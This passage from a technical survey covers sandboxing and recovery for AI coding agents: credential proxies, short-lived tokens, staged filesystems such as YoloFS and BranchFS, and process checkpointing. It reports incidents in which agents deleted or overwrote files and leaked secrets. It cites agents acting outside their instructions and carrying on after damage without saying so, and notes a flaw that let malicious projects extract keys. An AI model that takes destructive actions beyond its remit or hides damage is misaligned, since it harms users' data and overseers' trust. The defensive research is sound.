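With egress rules in place, an agent still holds the keys it needs for its work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* confirms that a since-patched flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let a malicious project extract the user's API keys before the user had agreed to trust the project.

A credential proxy keeps keys out of the sandbox. A billing script, for example, sends its refund request with a placeholder in place of the key. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the request against its rules, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the payment provider. The operator has to tie each key to one service, or the proxy would send the payment key to any host the agent named. The proxy should also remove keys from replies, since a service might repeat one in an error message.

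When a proxy holds the key, the agent can use the key but can't print it, save it or give it to an attacker. The agent loses access when the operator shuts down the proxy. But while the proxy is running, a hijacked agent can still do anything that both the key and the proxy's rules permit.

A credential proxy can also help prevent uploads to an attacker's account on hosts that accept uploads. If it replaces any credential sent from inside the sandbox with the company's own, the attacker's key no longer works. The upload then fails or ends up in the company's account, where the company can find and delete it. An HTTP proxy won't work for the invoice database because it can't interpret PostgreSQL's protocol. A proxy built for that protocol could supply the password, and a database account with few permissions would limit what the agent can change.

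### Narrow, short-lived tokens

Permissions that depend on what a service's records mean are easier to enforce in the service itself than in a proxy. Many services issue tokens, which are credentials with a limited set of permissions and an expiry time. A token might allow its holder to read invoices but not issue refunds, and the service enforces this wherever the request comes from. If a token leaks, a thief gets only those permissions, and only until it expires.

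An operator can restrict a token only as far as the service allows. If a payment provider's narrowest permission is "issue refunds", a token with that permission allows incorrect refunds as well as correct ones, to any customer. Making the token expire after ten minutes stops a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a wrong refund, which takes less than a second.

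Agents also tend to keep permissions longer than they need them. The *Balkanization* review describes PORTICO, a design that issues a revocable token for each part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is done. In the billing task, the agent would lose the ability to issue refunds before it started on the email. This would limit honest mistakes as well as attacks, and the review cites measurements in which agents took well-meant actions outside their instructions at rates of up to 17.1%. There is still little research in this area. Of the 39 papers in the review, two are mainly about identity and credential delegation, and one is about egress.

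### Applying the controls to the refund, the email and the key

| Control | Step 4: refund | Step 5: email | Step 6: API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Blocks it | Blocks it | The agent can read the key, and the harness may send it to the model provider |
| Allowed domains | Permits any refund if the provider is on the list | Permits any message if the mail service is on the list | Blocks sending the key to unlisted hosts |
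| Method and path rules | Permit refunds, but can block other payment operations | Permit sending, but can block reading the mailbox | Don't recognise a key inside a permitted request |
| Credential proxy | The agent can issue refunds but can't copy the payment key | The agent can send email but can't copy the mail password | The file contains only a placeholder |
| Narrow, short-lived token | Limits refunds as far as the provider allows | Limits sending as far as the mail service allows | A leaked key soon stops working |

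Suppose that in step 4, the refund, the company owes one customer $40. The operator could use a proxy that permits a single refund request for that customer, up to $40, and adds the payment key itself. The limit must come from a source that the agent can't change. If the proxy took it from the invoice table, which the agent updated in step 3, an error in that update would produce a wrong refund that passed the check.

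The email in step 5 is harder to limit because the risk is mostly in its text. A proxy can set the recipient's address, but the message might still include another customer's details. The company could use a template in which the agent fills in only the customer's name and the amount, or have a person approve each message before it goes out. If the agent's email tool runs outside the sandbox, the company has to build these limits into the tool.

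In step 6, the key can still reach the model provider even if the sandbox has no network, because a harness outside the sandbox has its own connection. The company can prevent this by putting a placeholder in the configuration file and leaving the real key with the proxy. If the agent has already read a real key, a short expiry limits the damage until the company revokes the key.

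## Filesystem staging and snapshots

A coding agent has to be able to change the files in its project, so access restrictions can't fully protect them. The operator can protect them by keeping old versions, and there are three common ways to do this.

- **A staged change** stays apart from the real files until someone commits it. If the agent deletes the billing script in a staging area, the script disappears for the agent's programs but not for anyone else.
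- **A snapshot** doesn't hold anything back. The agent changes the real files, and the operator can return to the saved version later.
- **A Git commit** is also a saved version, but it covers only the files that someone has told Git, the standard version-control program, to track.

Committing a staged change applies it to the real filesystem, whereas a Git commit only records a version in the project's history.

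### Reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

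The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. The analysis of impact covers these 207 cases and excludes the other 83 reports, which described weaknesses that had not demonstrably hurt anyone. Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of the 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm extended outside the project to system files, personal files or secrets. One agent corrupted the user's settings file while installing a tool, then deleted the file and the access tokens in it.

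Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance with a single Git command. Among the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time.

These percentages describe what people chose to post, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. Someone who loses a home folder is much more likely to write about it than someone who restores one file in ten seconds, so the 40% is probably too high for file damage in general. Leaks are probably underreported because many victims never notice them. The sample also favours products with public issue trackers. The reports are better evidence of the kinds of damage that recovery tools need to handle, which clearly include damage outside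 the project.

### Git as a recovery tool

Git can restore any committed version as long as the history survives, but it doesn't protect work done since the last commit. In one report, Google's Gemini CLI ran two Git cleanup commands and deleted 11.5 hours of uncommitted work. Git also keeps no copies of files it is set to ignore, which Zhong and colleagues point out are often sensitive or large.

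Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete. Claude Code once ran a delete command from a project's top folder instead of its build folder, and destroyed `.git` along with at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. Another agent deleted a backup of the `.git` folder, and the user recovered the history only because the disk had ZFS snapshots. Pushing commits to a separate server also preserves a copy, provided the agent can't rewrite the history there.

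Some harnesses have their own undo. OpenDev, the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves a file's contents before one of its editing tools changes the file, so a single command can reverse the latest edit. This doesn't cover changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also takes Git snapshots separate from the project's own history. Its undo command can compare the current files with a snapshot and restore those that differ.

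### Lower and upper layers

An overlay filesystem catches changes from shell commands as well, because every program in the sandbox opens files through it. Linux's version, OverlayFS, shows programs two directory trees merged into one, as Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, its official documentation. The lower layer holds the original files, and OverlayFS never writes to it. The upper layer starts empty and receives all changes.

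Suppose the lower layer contains `billing.py`. When the agent opens it for writing, OverlayFS creates a file with the same name, owner and permissions in the upper layer and copies the contents into it. This is called copy-up. The agent's edit goes into the new file, which hides the original from then on.

If the agent then deletes `old_rates.csv`, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout under that name in the upper layer. A program that looks for the file reaches the whiteout first and gets the usual "file not found" error.

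| | Lower layer | Upper layer | The agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Original `billing.py`, `old_rates.csv` | Empty | Both original files |
| After the edit | The same | Edited `billing.py` | Edited `billing.py`, `old_rates.csv` |
| After the deletion | The same | Edited `billing.py`, whiteout for `old_rates.csv` | Edited `billing.py` |

To discard the agent's work, the operator unmounts the overlay and deletes the upper layer. OverlayFS has no commit operation, as Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. Keeping the work therefore needs a separate program to copy the changed files into the original folder and delete every file there that has a whiteout.

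Brown warns that the overlay's behaviour is undefined if the underlying files change while it is mounted. A developer who wants to keep working on the project during that time should therefore give the agent's overlay a separate copy or snapshot as its lower layer.

Copy-up normally copies the whole file, so changing one line of a 1 GB log writes 1 GB to the upper layer. Some filesystems can avoid this by sharing unchanged blocks between the two copies. Renaming an original file also copies it, even though its contents stay the same.

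A single upper layer also holds only the combined result of all the agent's commands. To undo the fifth command and keep the first four, the operator would have to freeze the upper layer after each command and put a new one on top. A file lookup may then have to search every layer. When Zhong and colleagues tried this with OverlayFS, it failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers was too long for the kernel to accept.

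### Staging, snapshots and permissions in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem for agents, to avoid these drawbacks. It covers the machine's entire file tree, so it also stages changes to a user's home folder.

YoloFS stores the contents of changed files in one flat folder of numbered files. A table in memory maps each changed path to a numbered file, to a file in the original filesystem, or to nothing if the agent has deleted it. If the agent renames `invoices.csv` to `march.csv`, YoloFS points the new name at the original file and the old name at nothing, without moving any contents until the user commits the change.

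YoloFS also records every change to the table in a journal and, by default, adds a snapshot marker after each command. The first time a program opens a staged file for writing after a marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, it rebuilds the table from the journal. Ordinary file access uses only the current table, so it doesn't slow down as snapshots accumulate. The journal also keeps changes abandoned in a rollback, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if the rollback was a mistake.

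After each command, the agent gets a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. At the end of the session, the user reviews the result and commits or discards it. The agent can't commit or discard changes itself. A commit replaces the original file with the staged copy, so it would presumably erase any edits a colleague had made to the original in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

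Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also has a permission system. For each path, the user can allow access, deny it, allow only reads, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a program reaches a path marked "ask", the kernel pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation, such as reading an SSH key. The user can answer for that one access or for all future ones, and YoloFS denies the request if no answer comes in time.

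Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the user doesn't have to predict every file a task will need. Landlock, by contrast, lets a running process give up access but never regain it.

### Tests of YoloFS

To test whether agents could catch damage, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a code checker deleted source files. The harmful code was in a readable script in some tasks and in a compiled program without source code in others. The researchers ran Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS.

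Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program first and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in 8 tasks. For instance, after the code checker ran, the agent saw that two files were gone, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and restored the snapshot.

The agent accepted the changes in the other 3 tasks because they seemed to fit the request. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. All these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

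The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot in the list of changes. A large build can change thousands of files, and an agent or a tired user could easily miss one bad deletion. The tests show that an agent can often recognise damage when it sees a short list of effects, but the result of 8 out of 11 may not carry over to larger projects.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project or behind a symbolic link (a file that points to another path).

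| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, but Codex did equally well without it. The test program approved every request, so these figures don't show whether real users would make better decisions when they see a path instead of a command.

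Speed is unlikely to deter anyone from using YoloFS. In a test that built and modified the Linux kernel, it was as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

### Automatic rollback after a failed command

With YoloFS, the agent or the user decides when to undo changes. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that decides automatically. The prototype is based on database transactions, in which a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all.

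The prototype first sorts commands by their text. It runs commands on a safe list directly and blocks those it recognises as destructive. Before running any other command, it copies the whole workspace. It then restores the copy if the command's exit code indicates failure and deletes the copy if the code indicates success.

Yan tested 10 scenarios in one Python project of about 250 MB. The prototype blocked all 20 attempts at forbidden commands and restored the workspace after all 20 induced failures. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction. But installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra time went on copying the workspace, so it would grow with the size of the project. A copy-on-write snapshot would avoid most of this copying, and Yan mentions ZFS snapshots as a possible improvement.

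Relying on the exit code is a bigger weakness, because a program's report of success is a poor guide to whether the user wanted the result. A cleanup script that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, and the prototype would then delete the only remaining copy of that folder. Test programs normally report failure when a test fails, so the prototype would roll back the workspace and might delete the log needed to diagnose the failure. A small set of scenarios built around blocked commands and commands that fail outright would not reveal either problem.

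Yan also acknowledges that restoring files can't "un-send" a request to an outside service, and suggests compensating actions for such cases. This limit applies to every design in this section.

### Parallel branches and the first commit

Some harnesses have an agent try several solutions at once and keep one. Each attempt needs its own branch of the files, or the attempts would overwrite each other's work. Wang and Zheng, who also developed Sandlock, built BranchFS for this purpose.

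BranchFS freezes the original folder and gives each branch a separate layer for its changes. As in OverlayFS, the first edit to a file copies the whole file into the branch, and a marker records each deletion. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original folder held 100 files or 10,000. A branch can have branches of its own, and each branch commits to its immediate parent.

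Merging is difficult when two branches both contain changes worth keeping. Suppose one branch renames the function `round_amount` to `round_cents` in `billing.py` and updates every call to it. Another branch adds a file, `credit_notes.py`, that calls `round_amount`. Both branches pass their tests, and they have changed different files, so a program that compares file names finds no conflict. If the operator combines them, `credit_notes.py` calls a function that no longer exists. If both branches had edited `billing.py`, copying in one version after the other would erase the first. Merging therefore needs a rule, and a safe rule usually includes testing the combined result. Merging two versions of a database raises the same problem.

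BranchFS avoids merging with a rule called **first-commit-wins**. When one branch commits, BranchFS applies the branch's deletions and changed files to the parent and invalidates the sibling branches, so they can no longer commit. Abandoning a branch doesn't affect its siblings. BranchFS freezes the parent while branches exist, which prevents the committing branch from conflicting with newer edits there but also prevents a colleague from editing the project through BranchFS.

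The rule suits several attempts at the same bug, where one working fix is enough, but it suits divided work badly. If one branch fixes the script and another writes its documentation, one of the two is lost. Because the first branch to finish may not be the best, the accompanying Python library can also run all the attempts, score them and commit only the one with the best score. Wang and Zheng list merging several branches as future work. They also propose a new system call, not yet built, that would stop the programs running in losing branches.

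Measurements of BranchFS's speed differ widely. In its developers' tests, its fastest mode read a file at 82% of the normal rate, and writes were faster than normal because BranchFS delays the final write to disk until the commit. Zhong and colleagues, whose YoloFS competes with BranchFS, found that its writes were about 85% slower than Ext4's. They used much smaller requests, which may explain part of the gap. They also found that a bug stopped BranchFS from getting past the first build in their Linux kernel test.

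### Open files, outside writes and secrets

A program that opens a file stays connected to that file and doesn't look up the name again, so with an overlay it can end up reading an outdated copy. This can happen when a program opens a file for reading and then opens it again for writing, because the second opening triggers copy-up and the two connections then lead to different files. Howells (2015), in *overlayfs*, proposed a kernel warning for programs that do this. OverlayFS's current documentation lists a narrower case, in which a program that has mapped an original file into memory doesn't see later changes.

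Rolling back is harder while files are open. OverlayFS fixes its layers at mount time, and changing them requires unmounting it, which the kernel doesn't allow while a program has a file open there. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) modifies OverlayFS so that it can switch layers without closing files. The next time a program uses an open file, the kernel checks whether the layers have changed and, if they have, looks up the path again. If the file exists in the restored version, the program reads that version. If the file existed only in the discarded changes, the program can keep using an unnamed copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the folder. The program may still have contents from before the rollback in its memory, so DeltaBox restores memory together with files.

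An overlay that covers only the project directory misses changes a build makes elsewhere, such as the downloads and settings that package managers often store in the user's home folder. A Git repository misses them too. DeltaBox checkpoints only the task's repository, so a rollback doesn't restore the virtual machine's other files. In BranchFS, a symbolic link inside a branch can point to an absolute path outside it, and a program that writes through the link changes the real file.

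YoloFS handles these cases because it covers the whole file tree, but it captures only the file operations of programs that run inside it. If the agent asks a database server already running outside YoloFS on the same machine to change some rows, the server writes directly to the disk and YoloFS cannot stage the changes.

Rollback doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so access has to be controlled before the read. One user found that the sandbox in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent read any file on the machine. The agent printed a package registry token, which then went to the model.

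### The billing script and the API key

All of these tools can help with step 1, the edit to the billing script, but they protect different versions of it. Git can restore the last committed version, without any changes made since. OverlayFS, BranchFS and YoloFS leave the original in place, including any uncommitted changes, and let the operator compare it with the agent's version before accepting anything. Yan's prototype would copy the script before a shell command edited it, then delete the copy if the command succeeded. A command that introduced a wrong refund formula could still succeed, and the formula would then stay in the script.

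None of these tools reverses what the edited script has already done to the invoice database.

In step 6, the agent reads an API key from a configuration file, and only YoloFS's permission rules can prevent that. In the published tests, YoloFS didn't ask about files inside the project, so it would probably let the agent read a key stored there unless the user had added a rule. It records only the accesses it blocks or asks about, so the user might not see the read in the final review. A rule denying access would stop the agent, but it would also stop the billing script if the agent runs it, since both read the file through YoloFS. A credential proxy avoids this problem.

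## Checkpoints that save files and running processes together

Restoring an earlier version of the billing script doesn't bring back the test server that the agent started in step 2. The server's cache exists only in the memory of a running process, so returning to the state just after step 2 requires a checkpoint of both the process and the files.

### Why files and memory must match

A checkpoint is consistent if its files and process memory record the sandbox at the same moment. Suppose a project file, `rates.csv`, sets a tax rate of 20%. The test server reads this file each time it calculates a total, then caches the result. After a request for invoice A, which is $100 before tax, the cache holds $120. The operator then saves a checkpoint. Later, the agent changes the rate to 25% and clears the cache. After the next request for invoice A, the cache holds $125.

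Invoice B is also for $100, but the server hasn't calculated its total yet. If the operator rolls back now, the server's responses will depend on what the rollback restores.

| What the operator restores | Rate in the file | Invoice A, from the cache | Invoice B, newly calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 20% | $125 | $120 |
| Process only | 25% | $120 | $125 |
| Both | 20% | $120 | $120 |

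After either partial restore, the server gives two different totals for identical invoices, and the agent may look for a bug in a working script. Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox, describe the same two failures.

A checkpoint has to capture the files and the running processes at the same moment. If the system copies the files first and the agent changes the rate before the system copies the memory, the saved files and memory won't match. Systems avoid this by freezing the processes during the save or by saving between two of the agent's actions. When they restore a checkpoint, they also have to put the files back before the process continues.

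### Dumping processes with CRIU

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, is a Linux tool that writes running processes to disk. According to *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of methods for moving running software between machines, CRIU freezes the process through the interface that debuggers use and collects its details from the kernel. It then injects a small piece of code that writes out the process's memory, and removes that code afterwards. The dump holds the memory pages, open file descriptors, processor registers and signal settings, according to *XMPIaaS* (2026). To restore the process, CRIU loads each page at its original address and continues from the instruction where the process stopped.

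A dump records which files a process had open, but usually not their contents, so the operator also needs a filesystem snapshot. Red Hat warns that the program libraries on disk must be exactly those the process had loaded, because the restored program expects each function at the same address. If an agent upgrades a library and the operator then restores only the process, the program may crash.

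By default, CRIU kills the processes after dumping them. CRIU's *Final states* explains that if they kept running, they might delete a file or close a connection that the dump depends on. An agent usually needs its processes to continue after a checkpoint, so the operator has to tell CRIU to leave them running. The CRIU manual, in the copy published by Debian, calls this option "pretty dangerous" and says to take a filesystem snapshot with the dump.

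CRIU can't save every process. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists programs that use most types of hardware devices, programs with a debugger attached and graphical programs connected to an ordinary Linux display. A coding agent may therefore be unable to save a checkpoint during a debugging session. A restored process may also differ slightly from the original, for example in its start time and internal socket numbers, and software that relies on these can break.

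Live network connections are difficult because the other end is outside the checkpoint. Each side of a TCP connection, the usual kind for web and database traffic, counts the bytes it has sent and received. CRIU can save and restore these counts, according to CRIU's *TCP connection*, provided the sandbox has the same IP address and something blocks incoming packets in the meantime. This works better for moving a program to another machine than for rolling it back. If the test server has exchanged more messages with the invoice database since the checkpoint, its restored counts are behind the database's, and the connection will probably fail.

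Dumps take longer as processes use more memory, and simultaneous dumps slow each other down. On a server with fast local disks, Wu and colleagues needed 47 seconds for 64 simultaneous dumps of 1 GB each. Incremental dumps reduce the work by saving only the pages changed since the previous dump. But Guo and colleagues point out in their work on PLANARIAN that the first dump after a restore must be full. CRIU doesn't build on an older dump if the process started after that dump, because it could combine the new process's pages with the memory of a process that has exited. CRIU always treats a restored process as new, so an agent that frequently rolls back loses much of the saving. PLANARIAN works around this without changing CRIU.

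### Forking a frozen template

In Linux, the `fork` system call creates a second process with the same memory as the first. The two processes share pages through copy-on-write, so the kernel copies only the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. A checkpoint system can fork a process and freeze the copy as a template. To restore the checkpoint, the system forks the template and lets the new copy run. The template stays frozen, so it can be used again.

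This is much faster than reading memory from disk, but `fork` copies only the thread (a line of execution inside a process) that calls it. If another thread held a lock on some data, the copy inherits the lock and has no thread to release it. The copy also gets a new process ID, and `fork` doesn't duplicate any other processes the program has started. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a tool with several threads or processes will crash or hang if a developer simply adds a `fork` call to it. Templates also take up memory, and they disappear if the machine fails.

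TimeTravelContainer avoids the thread problem by duplicating a whole container. It builds on gVisor, whose Sentry already records the container's processes, threads, files and internal connections. The system copies those records and uses copy-on-write for memory, so the original and the clone share each page until one of them changes it. It needs neither root access nor changes to the host kernel. Its developers tested it on Cadence Innovus, a chip-design program that holds a great deal of data in memory. Cloning a session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds when Innovus saved its state to files and reloaded them. Most of the memory in such a program never changes after it loads a design, so the test is close to an ideal case for copy-on-write.

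*TClone* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that operate graphical desktops. The system first creates a runnable branch with shared memory, then writes a durable checkpoint in the background. The agent can start work on the branch immediately, but presumably loses it if the machine fails before the checkpoint is complete.

### Snapshots of a whole virtual machine

A virtual-machine snapshot saves the guest's entire memory, including its kernel. The snapshot software doesn't have to find or rebuild individual processes, because the guest's threads, locks and terminals are all data in that memory.

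Firecracker's snapshots cover memory but not the contents of the virtual disk, so the operator has to save the disk at the same moment. Some services save both. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes images for its Lambda MicroVMs service that include the memory of every running process, the root filesystem and open network connections. Saved connections may not work, however. According to its documentation, Firecracker doesn't guarantee network connectivity after a snapshot resumes, because the restored memory records a connection as open when the service at the other end may have closed it.

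The main drawback of a snapshot is its size, because it includes everything in the guest's memory, even if the agent has changed only one small program since the last snapshot. Incremental snapshots are smaller, but the machine still has to pause. The guest can start running again quickly because Firecracker loads pages from the snapshot only when the guest uses them. Starting several machines from one snapshot gives them duplicate identifiers, which is mainly a concern for cloud services.

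### Terminal sessions and StateFork

An agent that works through a shell builds up state that later commands depend on, such as the current folder, exported variables and an activated Python environment. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found this state harder to save than expected. A shell is attached to a terminal device, so a checkpoint that saves only the shell process may not resume correctly. DAPLab built Waypoint, which tracks file changes, checkpoints processes and keeps the terminal session alive across a restore.

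The group also released StateFork, which gives agents one set of commands for running programs, taking snapshots and restoring them. It works with Docker, Podman (another container program), CRIU, Firecracker, gVisor and Waypoint, which makes them easy to compare. However, the same restore command recovers different things depending on the system underneath. Docker would restore the saved version of the billing script but not the running test server, while a Firecracker snapshot would also restore the server.

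DAPLab compared several of these systems on Terminal-Bench with an agent that saves promising states and returns to them to try something else. It also ran an agent 20 times per task from a clean start and kept the best result, which reached just under 30% accuracy after more than two hours. With Waypoint, the searching agent matched that in under 10 minutes and eventually did better. With Docker's file-only snapshots, it did about as well as the clean starts. Podman with CRIU restored process memory as well as files, but it gave worse results than Docker because its checkpoints took longer and the missing terminal state confused the agent.

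DAPLab developed Waypoint and describes the test only briefly, so the size of Waypoint's lead is uncertain. Still, the Podman result suggests that saving more state may not help if the checkpoint is slow and leaves out something the agent relies on.

### How Crab decides what to save

A system could avoid guessing by saving all files and processes after every turn (a model reply and the tool calls it makes). Most of those checkpoints would be unnecessary, so Wu and colleagues built Crab.

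In a pilot without Crab, Wu and colleagues restored the conversation and files but not process memory, and more than half of the interrupted tasks were left unfinished. A live model could rebuild some of what was missing, which helped when only the conversation was restored. When the files were restored too, the live model did worse than a replay of the recorded actions. They attribute this to repairs that pushed the run further from its original course.

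Crab decides what to save by observing what each turn did to the operating system. A proxy between the harness and the model detects the end of a turn when the harness sends its next request. A monitor then reports what has changed since the last checkpoint. It detects file changes by using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to record system calls that create, write, rename or delete files. It detects new and finished processes through the sandbox's cgroup, and memory changes by reading markers that the kernel sets on memory pages when a process writes to them.

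Crab counts only changes that last to the end of the turn. Even listing a folder starts a process, but Crab ignores it because it has exited by then. These rules would give roughly the following results for the billing task.

| Turn | Lasting change in the sandbox | What Crab saves |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the project folder | None | Nothing |
| Edits the billing script | One file | Files |
| Starts the test server | A new process, perhaps a log file | Processes, and files if there is a log |
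| Sends a request that fills the cache | Memory pages | Processes |
| Updates the 200 invoices | None, if the command writes no local files | Nothing |

The last row shows that an action can do harm even if it needs no checkpoint. The update changes a remote database, and Crab monitors only the sandbox. This doesn't affect recovery of a crashed sandbox, because the previous checkpoint still matches the local state. But an operator who used Crab's records to find the agent's important actions would miss the database update, the refund and the email.

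In the main evaluation, Crab skipped the checkpoint after 82% of turns by three coding agents (87% for Claude Code, 75% for SWE-agent and 70% for iFlow-cli). Agents spend many turns reading files, searching and running commands that have no lasting effect. Wu and colleagues checked the monitor against hand labels for 2,063 iFlow-cli turns. It missed no changes but falsely reported 34 file changes, each of which led only to an unnecessary file snapshot.

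Crab saves files with ZFS and processes with CRIU. If only the files have changed, it pairs the new file snapshot with the latest process dump. The two were taken at different times but form a consistent checkpoint, because the process state hasn't changed since the dump.

Checkpointing happens while the agent waits for the model. In the recorded runs, the median wait was between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds depending on the agent, and the median checkpoint took 0.1 seconds. If the model replies first, the proxy holds the reply until the checkpoint is complete.

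When a harness runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes on every turn, which would trigger a process dump each time. Crab avoids this by leaving the harness out of its monitoring, but a restore can then combine new files with an older harness. For example, if one turn appends "b" to a file that contains "a", a harness restored from before that turn would append it again and produce "abb". Crab prevents this by answering the harness's repeated requests from its log, without running the commands again, until the harness's state matches the files.

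### Crab's main evaluation

Wu and colleagues tested Crab on tasks from Terminal-Bench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in software projects. For each agent, they sampled 100 tasks it had already solved, replayed the recorded actions and caused one crash at a random point. The table shows the share of tasks that still ended correctly.

| Agent and tasks | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
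|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

File snapshots were enough for every SWE-bench task, because later steps rarely needed a process that the agent had left running. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on background processes. The replays may understate how well conversation-only recovery works in practice, because the pilot's live model repaired some of the damage.

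For work like SWE-bench, a simpler tool may be enough. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, saves an agent's messages and chosen folders and restores them into a new sandbox. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* states that running daemons, open sockets and memory are lost, and that the agent has to cope with this. By default, Inspect checkpoints only every 500,000 tokens, so a crash can wipe out a good deal of work. That interval seems reasonable for guarding against occasional crashes, but too long for undoing one bad command.

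The overhead of saving everything becomes clear when many sandboxes share a machine. Wu and colleagues ran up to 96 sandboxes on a 128-core server. The table shows how many seconds Claude Code took to complete a task, with one crash during the task in every column except the first.

| Sandboxes | No crash or checkpoints | Crab | Full checkpoint every turn | Restart from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
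| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

Full checkpoints added no measurable time with 16 sandboxes, but with 64 they took twice as long as restarting the task, because the sandboxes competed to write to the same disks. On SWE-bench, where nearly all checkpoints involved only files, full checkpoints added little time even with 96 sandboxes.

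Crab's developers also estimated what an agent would gain from having a rollback command. In one recorded run, Claude spent about three minutes trying to clean up after a virtual machine program that it couldn't kill and that kept a network port occupied. Replacing this and five other cleanup attempts with one-second rollbacks would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds. Claude didn't use the command, so the estimate assumes it would have known when to roll back and to which checkpoint.

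### A checkpoint and a restore in DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox to make checkpoints efficient enough to take after every action. It is meant for agents that search through many possible solutions and repeatedly return to earlier states. In their recorded runs, a single step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so a full copy at each step would mostly duplicate unchanged data.

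The system runs inside a Firecracker microVM and combines a modified OverlayFS with both `fork` and CRIU. A checkpoint proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's process finishes an action, shuts down its temporary threads and sends its request to the model.
2. The process forks. DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template, and the original continues.
3. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts a new writable layer on top.
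4. CRIU starts an incremental dump of the template in the background.
5. DeltaBox registers the files and memory as one checkpoint. If something fails before this step, no restore can use the incomplete version.

A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, not counting the background dump, and the fork takes up most of that time. This happens while the agent is waiting for the model, so it caused no delay in the tests.

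To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current process and switches back to the saved file layers while it forks the saved template. The new process waits until both have finished, then continues from just after the checkpoint. The restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If DeltaBox has deleted the template to free memory, it restores the process from the CRIU dump, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. CRIU achieves this speed by starting the process before all its memory has loaded and fetching pages as needed.

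Connections to the model usually depend on extra threads, so they would not survive a fork. DeltaBox keeps them in a separate proxy process that it neither forks nor restores. But if the agent has other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint, DeltaBox uses the CRIU dump instead of the template. The billing task's test server is likely to be such a child process, so the 1.86-millisecond figure probably wouldn't apply after step 2.

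Without a limit on the number of templates, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates, delete checkpoints that the search can no longer reach, or skip the process checkpoint after read-only commands such as `cat` and `grep`. In the developers' test, it could skip the process checkpoint in 77% of cases. This is close to Crab's share, although DeltaBox's choice is based on the text of a command and Crab's on its effects.

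A rollback restores only the agent's processes and the repository that DeltaBox manages, not the guest kernel, remote services or the microVM's other files. If the agent installs a package outside the repository, the package stays after a rollback, and the restored process may run with a library that it didn't have at the checkpoint, the same kind of mismatch that process-only checkpoints cause. Dong and colleagues say that database writes and similar remote operations need help from the service, such as transactions or compensating actions. After a restore, the system can repeat harmless requests such as package downloads, but repeating a refund could pay a customer twice.

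### Costs per event and at high density

Dong and colleagues replayed tree searches on SWE-bench issues with DeltaBox and five alternatives. Each search took about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores.

| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CRIU with file snapshots | 568 ms | 610 ms |
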